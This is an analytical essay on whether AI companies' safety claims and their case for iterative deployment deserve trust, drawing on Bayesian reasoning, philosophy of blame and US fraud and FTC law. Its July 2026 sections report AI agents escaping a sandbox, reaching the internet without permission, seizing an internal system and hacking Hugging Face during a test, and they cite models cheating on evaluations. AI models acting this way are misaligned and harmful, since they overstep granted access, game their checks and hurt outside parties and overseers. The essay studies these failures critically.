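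Most of these criticisms could be true even if the warnings are sincere. Shoker and Kokotajlo describe the warnings' effect, and a person can distract the public with something he truly fears. Kokotajlo takes the danger more seriously than most executives do. Rolfes attributes a motive to the companies, but he infers it from what they stand to gain, and they could gain whether or not they believed their warnings. The companies' opponents have interests too. Sacks advises an administration that doesn't want to regulate AI, and Jensen Huang, who told Trump that there was too much alarmism, runs a company that sells chips to AI developers.

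Alexander thinks all the marketing theories are "clearly false". His first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a survey published in 2024, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% said AI safety research should have a higher priority. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now spend their time warning about AI. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

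The survey is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products. It is weaker support for Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. He notes that most respondents were academics but gives no separate figures for academics and company staff, and without them we cannot tell whether the two groups differ. If industry researchers were more worried than academics, the reason could be that they know more, that worried people take jobs at these companies, or that alarm benefits their employers. If they were less worried, their salaries could be the reason. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer such a survey. Academics also benefit when their subject seems important, though much less than shareholders do.

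Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he wasn't an outsider in the way Alexander implies. But his warning is better evidence than a survey in one respect, because he gave up his job to raise the alarm and had nothing obvious to gain by frightening people about his life's work.

Alexander's second argument is that the executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. In October 2013, Dario Amodei, who didn't yet work in technology, debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who were worried about AI. In 2017, when he was an OpenAI employee, Amodei said in a podcast interview that he hoped rival developers could learn to cooperate on safety. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity."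 He wanted governments to regulate it.

This is strong evidence that these men didn't make up the danger to sell software. In 2013 there was almost nothing to sell, and anyone who warned of the danger risked looking foolish. The evidence is strongest for Amodei, who has held the view for thirteen years, in several jobs. It is a little weaker for Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator when he wrote his warning. In June of the same year he remarked that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Even if he was joking, as some people think, he was already considering the danger and the commercial opportunity together.

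An executive who has feared AI since 2013 can still choose to speak about it loudly in the month before a stock-market listing because his advisers say that investors like a responsible company. His warning would be sincere even though he timed it as marketing. Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that the executives are lying about their fears. It doesn't address Rolfes's claim that they are profiting from those fears, and probably no evidence about 2013 could.

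A more important gap lies between the belief that AI is dangerous and the belief that one should therefore build it. The second doesn't follow from the first. It needs further premises, roughly these:

- Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
- We would be more careful than the others.
- A careful developer can make the outcome better only if its models are among the most capable.

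Altman's 2015 warning already hinted at this reasoning. He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and thought that what happened with the first superhuman system would matter a great deal. Amodei took longer to reach it. In 2017 he feared an arms race and wanted developers to cooperate. By 2021 he had left OpenAI to found a competitor, Anthropic, after disputes with Brockman's more commercial faction, most of which he lost, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2026 Anthropic cited its competitors' progress as a reason for no longer promising to pause.

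None of the three premises is absurd, but each is vague, hard to test and pleasant to believe, and wishes influence beliefs most under those conditions. Nobody can show how a company's caution would have compared with that of rivals that hadn't caught up yet, and most people think they are more responsible than average. The premises also became more valuable to the people who held them. In 2015 they justified a nonprofit with uncertain funding, and by the end of 2026 they justified Amodei's and Brockman's fortunes and the jobs of thousands of employees.

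People who shared the fear but had no company to run have often reached a different conclusion. Hinton and Bengio campaign on the issue. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI and has put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%, left to found a nonprofit for alignment research. Kokotajlo runs an organization that warns about AI. Money may not have caused the disagreement, since people who already believed in building AI carefully were the most likely to start or join companies that do so. An executive's long record of worry is therefore no evidence that he fairly weighed the case for building AI. To judge whether he did, we would need to know what he believed about building it before he had the chance, and what evidence he has said would change his mind.

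## Whether the criticism needs to assume bad faith

Critics of iterative deployment often make claims about the companies' motives. They call the argument for it marketing, an excuse, or something the companies have talked themselves into. They may be right, but it is hard to prove what someone believes, and two serious criticisms don't require that proof. The first is that a company's claim that its releases are safe is weak evidence, because a company that profits from releases would probably call them safe whether or not they were. The second is that at least one premise of the argument for iterative deployment is false.

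### What a company's word is worth

The criticism of the company's word has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A statement is evidence for something only as far as the speaker would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false.
2. A company that profits from releasing a model would probably call the release safe even if it wasn't.
3. So the company's assurance is only weak evidence that the release is safe.

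Neither premise is about what the company believes. Its executives might call an unsafe model safe because they are lying, or because they read the test results with a launch in mind and everyone who would have objected has left. The conclusion doesn't imply that the release is dangerous, and anyone with other good evidence of safety can still rely on that evidence.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much value the assurance loses as evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then hears an insider's verdict. The right-hand columns give the probability that the model is safe, given each verdict.

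| Insider | Calls safe models safe | Calls unsafe models safe | After "safe" | After "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Motivated | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |
| Sincere believer who always says "safe" | 100% | 100% | 50% | never says it |
| Liar who always says "safe" | 100% | 100% | 50% | never says it |

If each insider assesses 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, the candid insider calls 90 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones safe, so 82% of her "safe" verdicts are right (90 of 110). The motivated insider calls 98 of the safe models and 70 of the unsafe ones safe, so 58% of hers are right (98 of 168). She recognizes slightly more of the safe models, but her "safe" verdicts are less reliable because she also passes most of the unsafe ones.

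An outsider learns no more about an AI model from a sincere safety claim than from a dishonest one. Even if he read the speaker's diary and found that she believed every word of her claim, he would know nothing more about the model.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an insider is candid or motivated. If the two are equally likely, hearing the insider say "safe" raises the probability of safety to 68%. Each motivated insider who says so multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.4, so it would take five of them, judging independently, to provide more evidence than one candid insider. Colleagues who hold the same shares and work towards the same launch date don't judge independently, so their agreement counts for less.

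OpenAI doesn't belong in the bottom rows of the table, because it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when the model clearly failed its tests. But nobody outside the company knows what share of models with mixed results it would approve. The experiments on financial interest and the pressures on doubters to leave make the premise plausible, but they aren't enough to estimate that share.

How much a reader discounts a company's safety claim should also depend on the kind of claim. A biased person can stretch a judgement such as "This model is safe" without noticing, but would find it much harder to unknowingly miscount. When OpenAI reports how many flags for serious misbehaviour Astra drew, a reader who suspects only motivated reasoning can largely accept the count, but should still ask which other counts the company made and didn't publish.

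### When an insider says "unsafe"

The motivated insider says "unsafe" about only 2 of the 100 safe models and 30 of the unsafe ones. When she calls a model unsafe, the chance that it is safe falls to 2 in 32, or about 6%, compared with 11% when her candid colleague says the same. Bad news from someone who leans towards good news therefore deserves more attention than bad news from a neutral person.

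David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, including Astra's, resigned from the company in the autumn of 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules won't fix this without a change of culture. Mowshowitz adds that Robinson isn't mainly worried about human extinction, so his complaint doesn't depend on the most disputed predictions about AI.

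OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more technical admission while still in his post. In a passage quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), he wrote that the values models learn in training can fail to generalize to new situations, and that it can be hard to be sure how models will act. His admission bears directly on the premise that lessons from one model carry over to the next.

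Such admissions deserve extra weight only if they go against the speaker's interest. Manton Reece, a software developer, wrote that passages like Pachocki's strengthened his belief that the big AI labs are fundamentally different from advertising companies such as Meta. If candour wins trust in this way, a company has some reason to be candid. Robinson no longer had a launch to protect when he spoke, which makes him more credible about OpenAI, but by then he was a public critic with a case to make.

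Leaving a company doesn't remove its influence either, and that influence can produce alarm as easily as optimism. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* praised Robinson as a fairly reliable narrator because he had joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the people predicting doom. But it suggested that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions, and found signs of this in how he talked about "rogue" AI.

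### Motive does not refute an argument

Defenders of the companies can object that criticism based on the companies' interests commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because the evidence supports it. Likewise, if the premises of the argument for iterative deployment are true and the conclusion follows, it doesn't matter that OpenAI had a strong financial interest in the conclusion.

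The objection succeeds against anyone who argues that release is dangerous because it is profitable. It doesn't apply to criticism of the company's trustworthiness, which gives people less reason to rely on its assurances but doesn't dispute its argument. It also doesn't apply to criticism of the argument's premises, which doesn't involve money.

In practice, though, an argument is hard to separate completely from the arguer's word. Readers can check every line of an algebraic proof by a tobacco company's chemist without trusting him, but if he reports that his laboratory rats stayed healthy, they have to trust that he included every rat in the count. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment combines reasoning that readers can check with reports they have to trust. Anyone can consider whether a weak model's failures are a good guide to a stronger model's, but only OpenAI knows how many failures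 it found in use, how many it might have found by testing longer, and which it chose to describe.

Philosophers have asked a related question about what a person should do when she learns that something irrelevant to the truth helped cause her own belief. In a much-discussed example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction about language that people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject. He had studied at Oxford, and suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard.

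Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that discovering such a cause does much by itself to undermine a belief. Cohen's discovery is troubling mainly because it draws attention to able people at Harvard who have considered the same arguments and reached the opposite view. Cohen could have learned about that disagreement without knowing what caused his own belief.

Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) offers a rule for when the cause of a belief should worry us. People should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think they are mistaken. Vavova contrasts this with the much harsher demand that people prove their own reliability from scratch. Nobody could meet that demand, because a person who sets aside everything she believes has nothing left to reason with.

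Under Vavova's rule, an AI executive has more to worry about than Cohen had. A critic who tells her "you would think differently if you worked for a campaign group" has mainly reminded her that people disagree. But the experiments with advisers and auditors give her a reason to expect error in a particular direction, towards whatever is profitable. She should become less confident that her releases are safe, though she needn't abandon the belief. Unlike an outsider, she can also go back to the test results and ask what she would have made of them if the model had been a competitor's.

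### Critics have interests too

An online argument between supporters of two organizations shows how quickly a charge of motivated reasoning can be turned against the other side. Mechanize is a start-up that works on making AI more capable, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. After Mechanize's founders published an essay attacking the evidence in a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a reader attributed the essay to motivated reasoning. Another reader replied that MIRI depends on donations from people who fear AI, so its leaders would lose their jobs if they announced that the danger was small.

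Others thought the two cases were unequal, because a successful start-up could make its founders billionaires, whereas Yudkowsky could probably earn a similar salary elsewhere. One of the founders answered that he had argued for the same views in public for years before the company existed. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had twice changed MIRI's mission sharply, and that a donor had given him money partly so that he would feel free to change his mind.

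One participant noted that the founder had defended himself against a charge of lying, which wasn't the criticism he faced. Years of consistent statements show that a person isn't lying, but people who deceive themselves are consistent too. The founder held his views before the money came, but pride in a position he had long defended could also have biased him. Hardly anyone discussed whether the essay was right.

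Critics can be biased too, and the calculation can account for this. Suppose a critic is as biased towards alarm as the motivated insider is towards reassurance, and calls 98% of unsafe models unsafe, but also 70% of safe ones. If the insider says "safe" and the critic says "unsafe", the two verdicts cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. The outsider then has to look at evidence that doesn't depend on either person's word, such as tests that other people can repeat.

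Critics can also make admissions against interest. If the alarm-prone critic calls a model safe, the probability that it is safe rises to 94%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports two real cases. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control, and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Anyone who gives Robinson's warning extra weight should also give extra weight to these two judgments.

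Another objection is that if a financial interest were enough to discredit testimony, we would have to ignore nearly every expert. Surgeons earn money from operations, climate scientists from grants, and structural engineers from the builders whose plans they approve.

But how often someone calls an unsafe thing safe depends on more than their interest in saying so. An engineer who approves a bad bridge knows she may lose her licence when it collapses. Customers will soon find out if an AI company is wrong to say that its new model makes fewer coding errors, so the company's word on this deserves considerable trust. They have no comparable way to discover that a policy of release has slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe ten years from now. The discount should be largest when the speaker has a strong interest and little chance of being found out, and it should be the same whichever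 side has the interest.

### July 2026

The premises of iterative deployment can be compared with events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, the company published a post about a model that had escaped its sandbox, and cited the escape as support for iterative deployment. That same day, its staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

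The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence of events:

- By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at around that time.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were misusing an internal system. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of that system, and took it offline. They made changes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
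- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to their test.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- On 20 July, OpenAI made the connection, and it told the public the next day.

METR's investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate harm was limited, but it could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

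The criticism of the premises holds whether or not the reassuring post of 20 July was meant to mislead. OpenAI's timeline allows a more innocent explanation. The company says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't grasped in early July what the agents' communications meant, and the people who wrote the post may have known nothing about the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but he said this on the day of the disclosure, before the earlier warnings were public.

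### OpenAI's defence of the method

OpenAI can reasonably argue that both episodes support its method. It turned the failures from internal use into new tests, and found that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. When it then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is real, though self-reported, evidence that developers can learn from failures.

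The company can add that the attack on Hugging Face didn't come from a deployed product. Its agents were taking a test of the most they could do, so OpenAI had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In later tests, giving models the instructions and software they normally have in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this view, the attack was a failure to contain a test, and is little evidence for or against releasing products in steps.

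Researchers outside OpenAI have made the general case well. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as their models improve. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment has turned out easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK." He adds that progress has been very smooth, and that a new model needs too much computing power to suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with his view because everyone survived it.

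But the defence has a drawback. If the attack came from a test, then even testing before release can harm outsiders, and a developer who takes very small steps still starts with some risk. OpenAI also measured the hundredfold reduction afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

### What would have counted against it

A result supports a method only if it is more likely when the method works than when it doesn't. Limited use of a powerful new model would probably reveal some failures whether or not OpenAI's gradual approach keeps models safe. By the rules of probability, if finding a failure should raise OpenAI's confidence in the approach, finding none would have to lower it. Yet if OpenAI had found none, it could have said that the approach was keeping models safe.

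To make the method testable, its defenders would have to say beforehand what they expect. Its premises suggest at least four predictions: failures will appear while they can still do little harm, developers will notice them quickly, developers will stop when they don't understand what is happening, and their corrections will make the same kind of failure rarer in later models.

The first prediction did fairly well in the internal trial, though even there OpenAI couldn't fully undo what the model had done. OpenAI soon removed the results the model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-breaking entries in the same contest cited them. This harmed nobody, but a dangerous discovery would have spread just as easily. The prediction failed much more clearly in the attack on Hugging Face.

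OpenAI noticed the trouble in the internal trial quickly enough to pause it, but took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to realize that its own agents were responsible. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, complained at the time that the agents hadn't hidden from the company and that "OpenAI just didn't look." The report OpenAI published a month later suggests a different problem. Monitoring tools raised alerts in June and July, and staff investigated them and had some of the information they needed, but let the test continue or restarted it.

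Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI conceded "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. This is the most damaging fact for the method, because a developer gains nothing from seeing a warning if it then carries on. OpenAI added that it was speaking with hindsight, which is fair. Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster found that warnings look far clearer once the outcome is known, and the staff on call in June had to judge an unfamiliar kind of alert.

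Outsiders can't easily settle how obvious the warnings were. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June and the decision not to stop the test.

The evidence on corrections is mixed. OpenAI's new safeguards worked in its replay, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. But another of its agents got past an internet filter that September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on its tests 12.6% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. These figures make it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the attack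 as an "outlier scenario", though most attempts to cheat are far less serious than a break-in.

Together, the two episodes that summer count against the assumption that developers will act on early failures before those failures become serious. Neither involved customers, so they provide little evidence about wide release.

### Objections to the premises

Some critics rejected the premises well before July 2026. One of the most detailed replies to OpenAI's 2025 text is MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which expresses its author's views and not necessarily the institute's. It first addresses OpenAI's premise that progress is continuous. Forecasters use "continuous" to mean that progress follows the existing trend, and a trend can be both predictable and extremely fast. OpenAI's text also says that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's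 more than today's does from the 1500s, and that this transformation will begin within a few years. If so, developers may have very little time to learn from each step, even if progress is continuous.

Gradual progress can also have abrupt effects. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that some models bring what he calls phase changes, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the new dangers. OpenAI's internal trial is a small example. Persistence and hacking skill may have improved gradually from one model to the next, but earlier models had always given up when the sandbox blocked them, and the model in the trial escaped.

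Some people inside the industry criticize the premise that lessons carry over. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones, partly because people can't reliably supervise a system smarter than they are, which may do things too complex for them to follow. Present models haven't reached that stage. If he is right, even a perfect record with today's models would leave the hardest problem untested. OpenAI made a similar point in July 2023, writing that its techniques for aligning AI would not scale to superintelligence. The MIRI author complains that the 2025 text doesn't address this earlier warning.

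Leike would answer that developers don't have to jump from today's systems to superintelligence and can improve their methods of supervision on the way. The disagreement is therefore about whether supervision will fail gradually, with plenty of visible mistakes, or whether models will begin to make mistakes that nobody can see. Researchers can't settle this from experience with present models, because people can still check most of what those models do.

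OpenAI also relies on layers of protection in case one fails. Mowshowitz supports this but doubts that the layers are independent, since the skills that let a model get past one would help it get past the others. Suppose there are four safeguards beyond the model's training, and each stops 90% of dangerous failures. One failure in 10,000 gets through all four if they work independently, but one in ten does if whatever defeats one defeats them all.

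The MIRI author's deepest objection is to how OpenAI argues from uncertainty. OpenAI says developers should learn about AI by deploying it, because nobody can foresee how it will behave. The author replies that if there is a decent chance of extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait. Scientists don't need to run an experiment that might kill everyone to find out whether it would, and a company that says its technology could cause extinction should have to show that it won't.

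OpenAI could answer that waiting has risks too, and that theorists who waited for better arguments got much of the last decade wrong. OpenAI also accepts in its text that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even given its benefits, and that it would then probably test the model in a secure setting. The idea of a secure setting has been less reassuring since July 2026. Both sides agree that developers should stop at some point, but they disagree about how close that point is and who has to prove it.

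Mowshowitz also argues that a policy of early release can leave society with less time to adapt, even though it gives more warning. He describes the release of ChatGPT as a starting gun that set off a huge increase in AI spending and drew money and attention to OpenAI. People saw what AI could do earlier than they otherwise would have, but the release probably also made the next systems arrive sooner.

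Both writers also speculate about motives. The MIRI author suggests that OpenAI has backed itself into a public-relations corner, and compares its talk of uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement about global warming. The tobacco comparison is risky because the tobacco companies' internal documents showed that senior people knew better, and nobody has produced such documents about iterative deployment. Every objection in the essay would be just as strong without the comparison and the remark about public relations.

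Mowshowitz separates motive from merit even more clearly. He thinks OpenAI's iterative deployment is "primarily a business case," but in the same essay he agrees that safety also justifies it, for now and with proper precautions. He calls this essentially a coincidence. He wants developers to use deployment partly to find out when to stop.

That condition shaped Mowshowitz's reply to the July 2026 post. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but he argued that iteration works only if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If a company patches one symptom after another, its models will fail less often in the ways it has already seen, but whatever makes them look for a way out will remain.

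OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Mowshowitz's view. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later came to see it as the work of models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks." A company that learns should change its diagnosis in response to evidence, as OpenAI did here. But this doesn't show that it can correct the cause, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone knows how.

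Other critics also faulted OpenAI over the incident without accusing anyone of insincerity. David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, refused to celebrate OpenAI's disclosure and said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue", because they were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, with a badly designed reward. If she is right, the attack was more like an ordinary engineering failure, but OpenAI is still responsible for it.

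### Charges that do need bad faith

Some accusations depend on a claim about someone's state of mind. Anyone who says a company lied has to identify the false statement and the person who made it, and show that this person didn't believe it at the time.

The available evidence doesn't show that OpenAI lied in its post of 20 July. The post said that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it restored access to the model several weeks before. OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, but they did so in a test with safeguards switched off, while the post's claim was about one model in monitored internal use. It isn't certain that the same model was involved. Mowshowitz used one nickname for both, while noting that they might be distinct. Even if they were the same, a critic alleging a lie would need evidence of what the post's writers knew that day, such as a message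 telling them about the attack before they published.

A charge of misleading the public requires different evidence. The critic can accept that every sentence in the post was true, but has to show that its writers knew something that would have changed how readers understood it, and left it out for that reason. If the writers knew that agents had seized control of an internal system in early July, they should have mentioned it in a post about how well OpenAI handles such failures. If they didn't know, the omission is evidence about communication inside OpenAI, not about their honesty.

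Anyone who accuses a company of cynical rationalization has to prove that its leaders released a model for reasons other than the safety argument they gave, and that they didn't believe that argument. A sales forecast written before anyone mentioned safety would support only the first point. To prove fraud, the accuser usually also has to show that the speaker meant others to rely on the falsehood, and often that those people lost something by relying on it.

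If critics accuse a company of bad faith without evidence, its executives can respond with old emails that show they meant what they said. The public may then conclude that the criticism has failed, even though nobody has defended the company's premises. A critic who argues only that those premises are false, or that the company's word is weak evidence, can accept the emails as genuine and still make the same argument.

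Bad faith is still worth proving where the evidence exists, because it affects what else outsiders can believe. If an executive is only biased, outsiders can discount her judgements and still mostly accept her figures. If she has knowingly lied about safety, they also have to doubt her figures and check for themselves whether anyone ran the tests.

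## What sincerity changes for blame, law and oversight

A critic can accept that an AI executive believed her own safety claim and still blame her for believing it, as Clifford blamed his shipowner. Philosophers disagree about how often such blame is fair.

### The executive who trusted her reviewers

Suppose the head of an AI company approves a release because an internal review found the model safe. The reviewers expected a bonus if the model launched on time, and they interpreted mixed results favorably. But they believed their conclusion, and so did she. The model then breaks into a hospital's computers.

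In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know the danger, but would have known it if he had read his medical journal. Smith called his failure to read the journal a "benighting act" because it left him ignorant of the danger. He meant well when he treated the baby, so any blame has to start from that earlier failure. It is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the injury, since a colleague who skipped the same journal but never treated such a baby was just as careless.

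To blame the executive in this way, we have to find her "benighting act", the earlier act or omission that kept her from knowing better. She may have approved the bonus scheme, or never asked how many models the reviewers had rejected. Either failure counts against her only if she had reason at the time to do better. She probably did, because evidence that financial interests bias reviewers has been public for decades.

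Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), agreed that blame for ignorance must come from an earlier failure, but argued that we usually have to look much further back to find it. If the executive didn't question the review because she sincerely thought it was sound, we have to ask whether she was to blame for thinking that, and so on. She is to blame only if we eventually reach a moment when she knew what she ought to do and didn't do it. Rosen thought such moments so hard to identify that we should rarely be confident in blaming people who acted from ignorance.

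Rosen would probably excuse an executive who copied her bonus scheme from a competitor and never saw a problem with it. He could blame her if she once thought someone outside the company should look at it but dropped the idea because the launch was close. An old email might show which happened, but often there will be no evidence either way.

William FitzPatrick objected in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from arrogance or complacency, even if they never noticed they were doing wrong. This seems right for an executive who dismisses every critic as an alarmist. On Rosen's view, the more thoroughly she has learned to ignore doubts, the better her excuse. But Rosen's argument is persuasive in the case of a new executive who inherited the review, asked sensible questions and got reassuring answers. The people who designed the review may be to blame instead, or possibly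 nobody is.

Even a complete excuse only protects her from blame. The company may still owe the hospital compensation, and its board can decide that someone else should judge the next release.

### One sentence under four rules

American courts and regulators can act against a company without deciding what its executives deserve. Some legal rules depend on what the speaker believed, while others depend on what the audience would have understood.

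Suppose the same executive approves the sentence "We believe our release process is safe" for the company's share prospectus and customer website, and she believes it is true. Neither the prospectus nor the website mentions that the reviewers earn bonuses when models launch on time, that they have approved every model so far, or that the company's testers complained that the process included no test of whether models could break into other systems.

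A false statement is fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In the classic English case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company's prospectus said it had the right to use steam power. The directors expected to get the official consent they still needed, but the authorities refused it. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they wrote. American fraud law follows the same basic principle.

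Investors who allege securities fraud in the United States must also meet a standard the Supreme Court set in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007): their complaint must make a guilty state of mind at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. Motivated reasoning counts as an innocent explanation, and it could explain almost any convenient statement by an executive. A fraud claim against this executive would therefore probably fail, unless the warnings were so plain that she must have understood them.

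People who deliberately avoid learning a fact can sometimes be held liable as if they had known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. The Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The standard requires more than carelessness or recklessness, because the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

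The court in this patent case took the idea from criminal law, where judges had long used it. The doctrine would cover the executive if she had strongly suspected a problem and told the testers to keep their report to themselves. It wouldn't cover ordinary motivated reasoning, because someone who has persuaded herself that the risk is low doesn't believe that a problem is highly probable. Even a self-deceiver who meets all of Mele's conditions needs only to see a "significant chance" that she is wrong, which may not be enough to meet the legal test.

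The rule for share offerings is stricter. In *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, "we believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead if the company hadn't consulted a lawyer, because an investor would normally assume that it had.

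An investor who reads that a release process is safe would probably assume that the review could have rejected a release. The executive's company didn't disclose the bonuses or the unbroken run of approvals, so investors, who wouldn't have to prove intent, might win even though she was sincere. Their case would be weaker if the company had omitted only the testers' complaint, because the court said a company needn't report every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement with six senior colleagues.

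The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can find a claim deceptive even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The sentence on the website could therefore be deceptive even if the executive sincerely believed it. The FTC would still have to show what customers took "safe" to mean, which is harder for a vague sentence about a process than for a claim about what a product will do.

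Her state of mind would affect the result as follows, assuming that the sentence mattered to its readers:

| What the executive thinks | Fraud | Share-offering rule | FTC deception rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process is unsafe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is probably unsafe, so she avoids finding out | Probably, since wilful blindness can stand in for knowledge | Probably | Yes |
| It is safe, because of a biased review she doesn't disclose | Probably not | Possibly | Possibly |
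| It is safe, after a careful review that missed something | No | Probably not | Only if customers took "safe" to promise more than the evidence supported |

Whether a company believed its claims matters again when the FTC seeks civil penalties. The agency can usually get them only if the company broke an earlier order or knowingly broke a specific rule, so a company's first deception case often ends with an order to stop.

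### The FTC's investigation and the share offerings

The FTC is now using these powers to investigate AI companies. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts across the industry, according to *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation had begun earlier in the year and also covers the evaluator METR.

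On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). With both kinds of document, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its own staff had found. The comparison could show that customers were likely to be misled, whether or not it reveals what anyone at the company believed.

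On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. They allege that it misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT.

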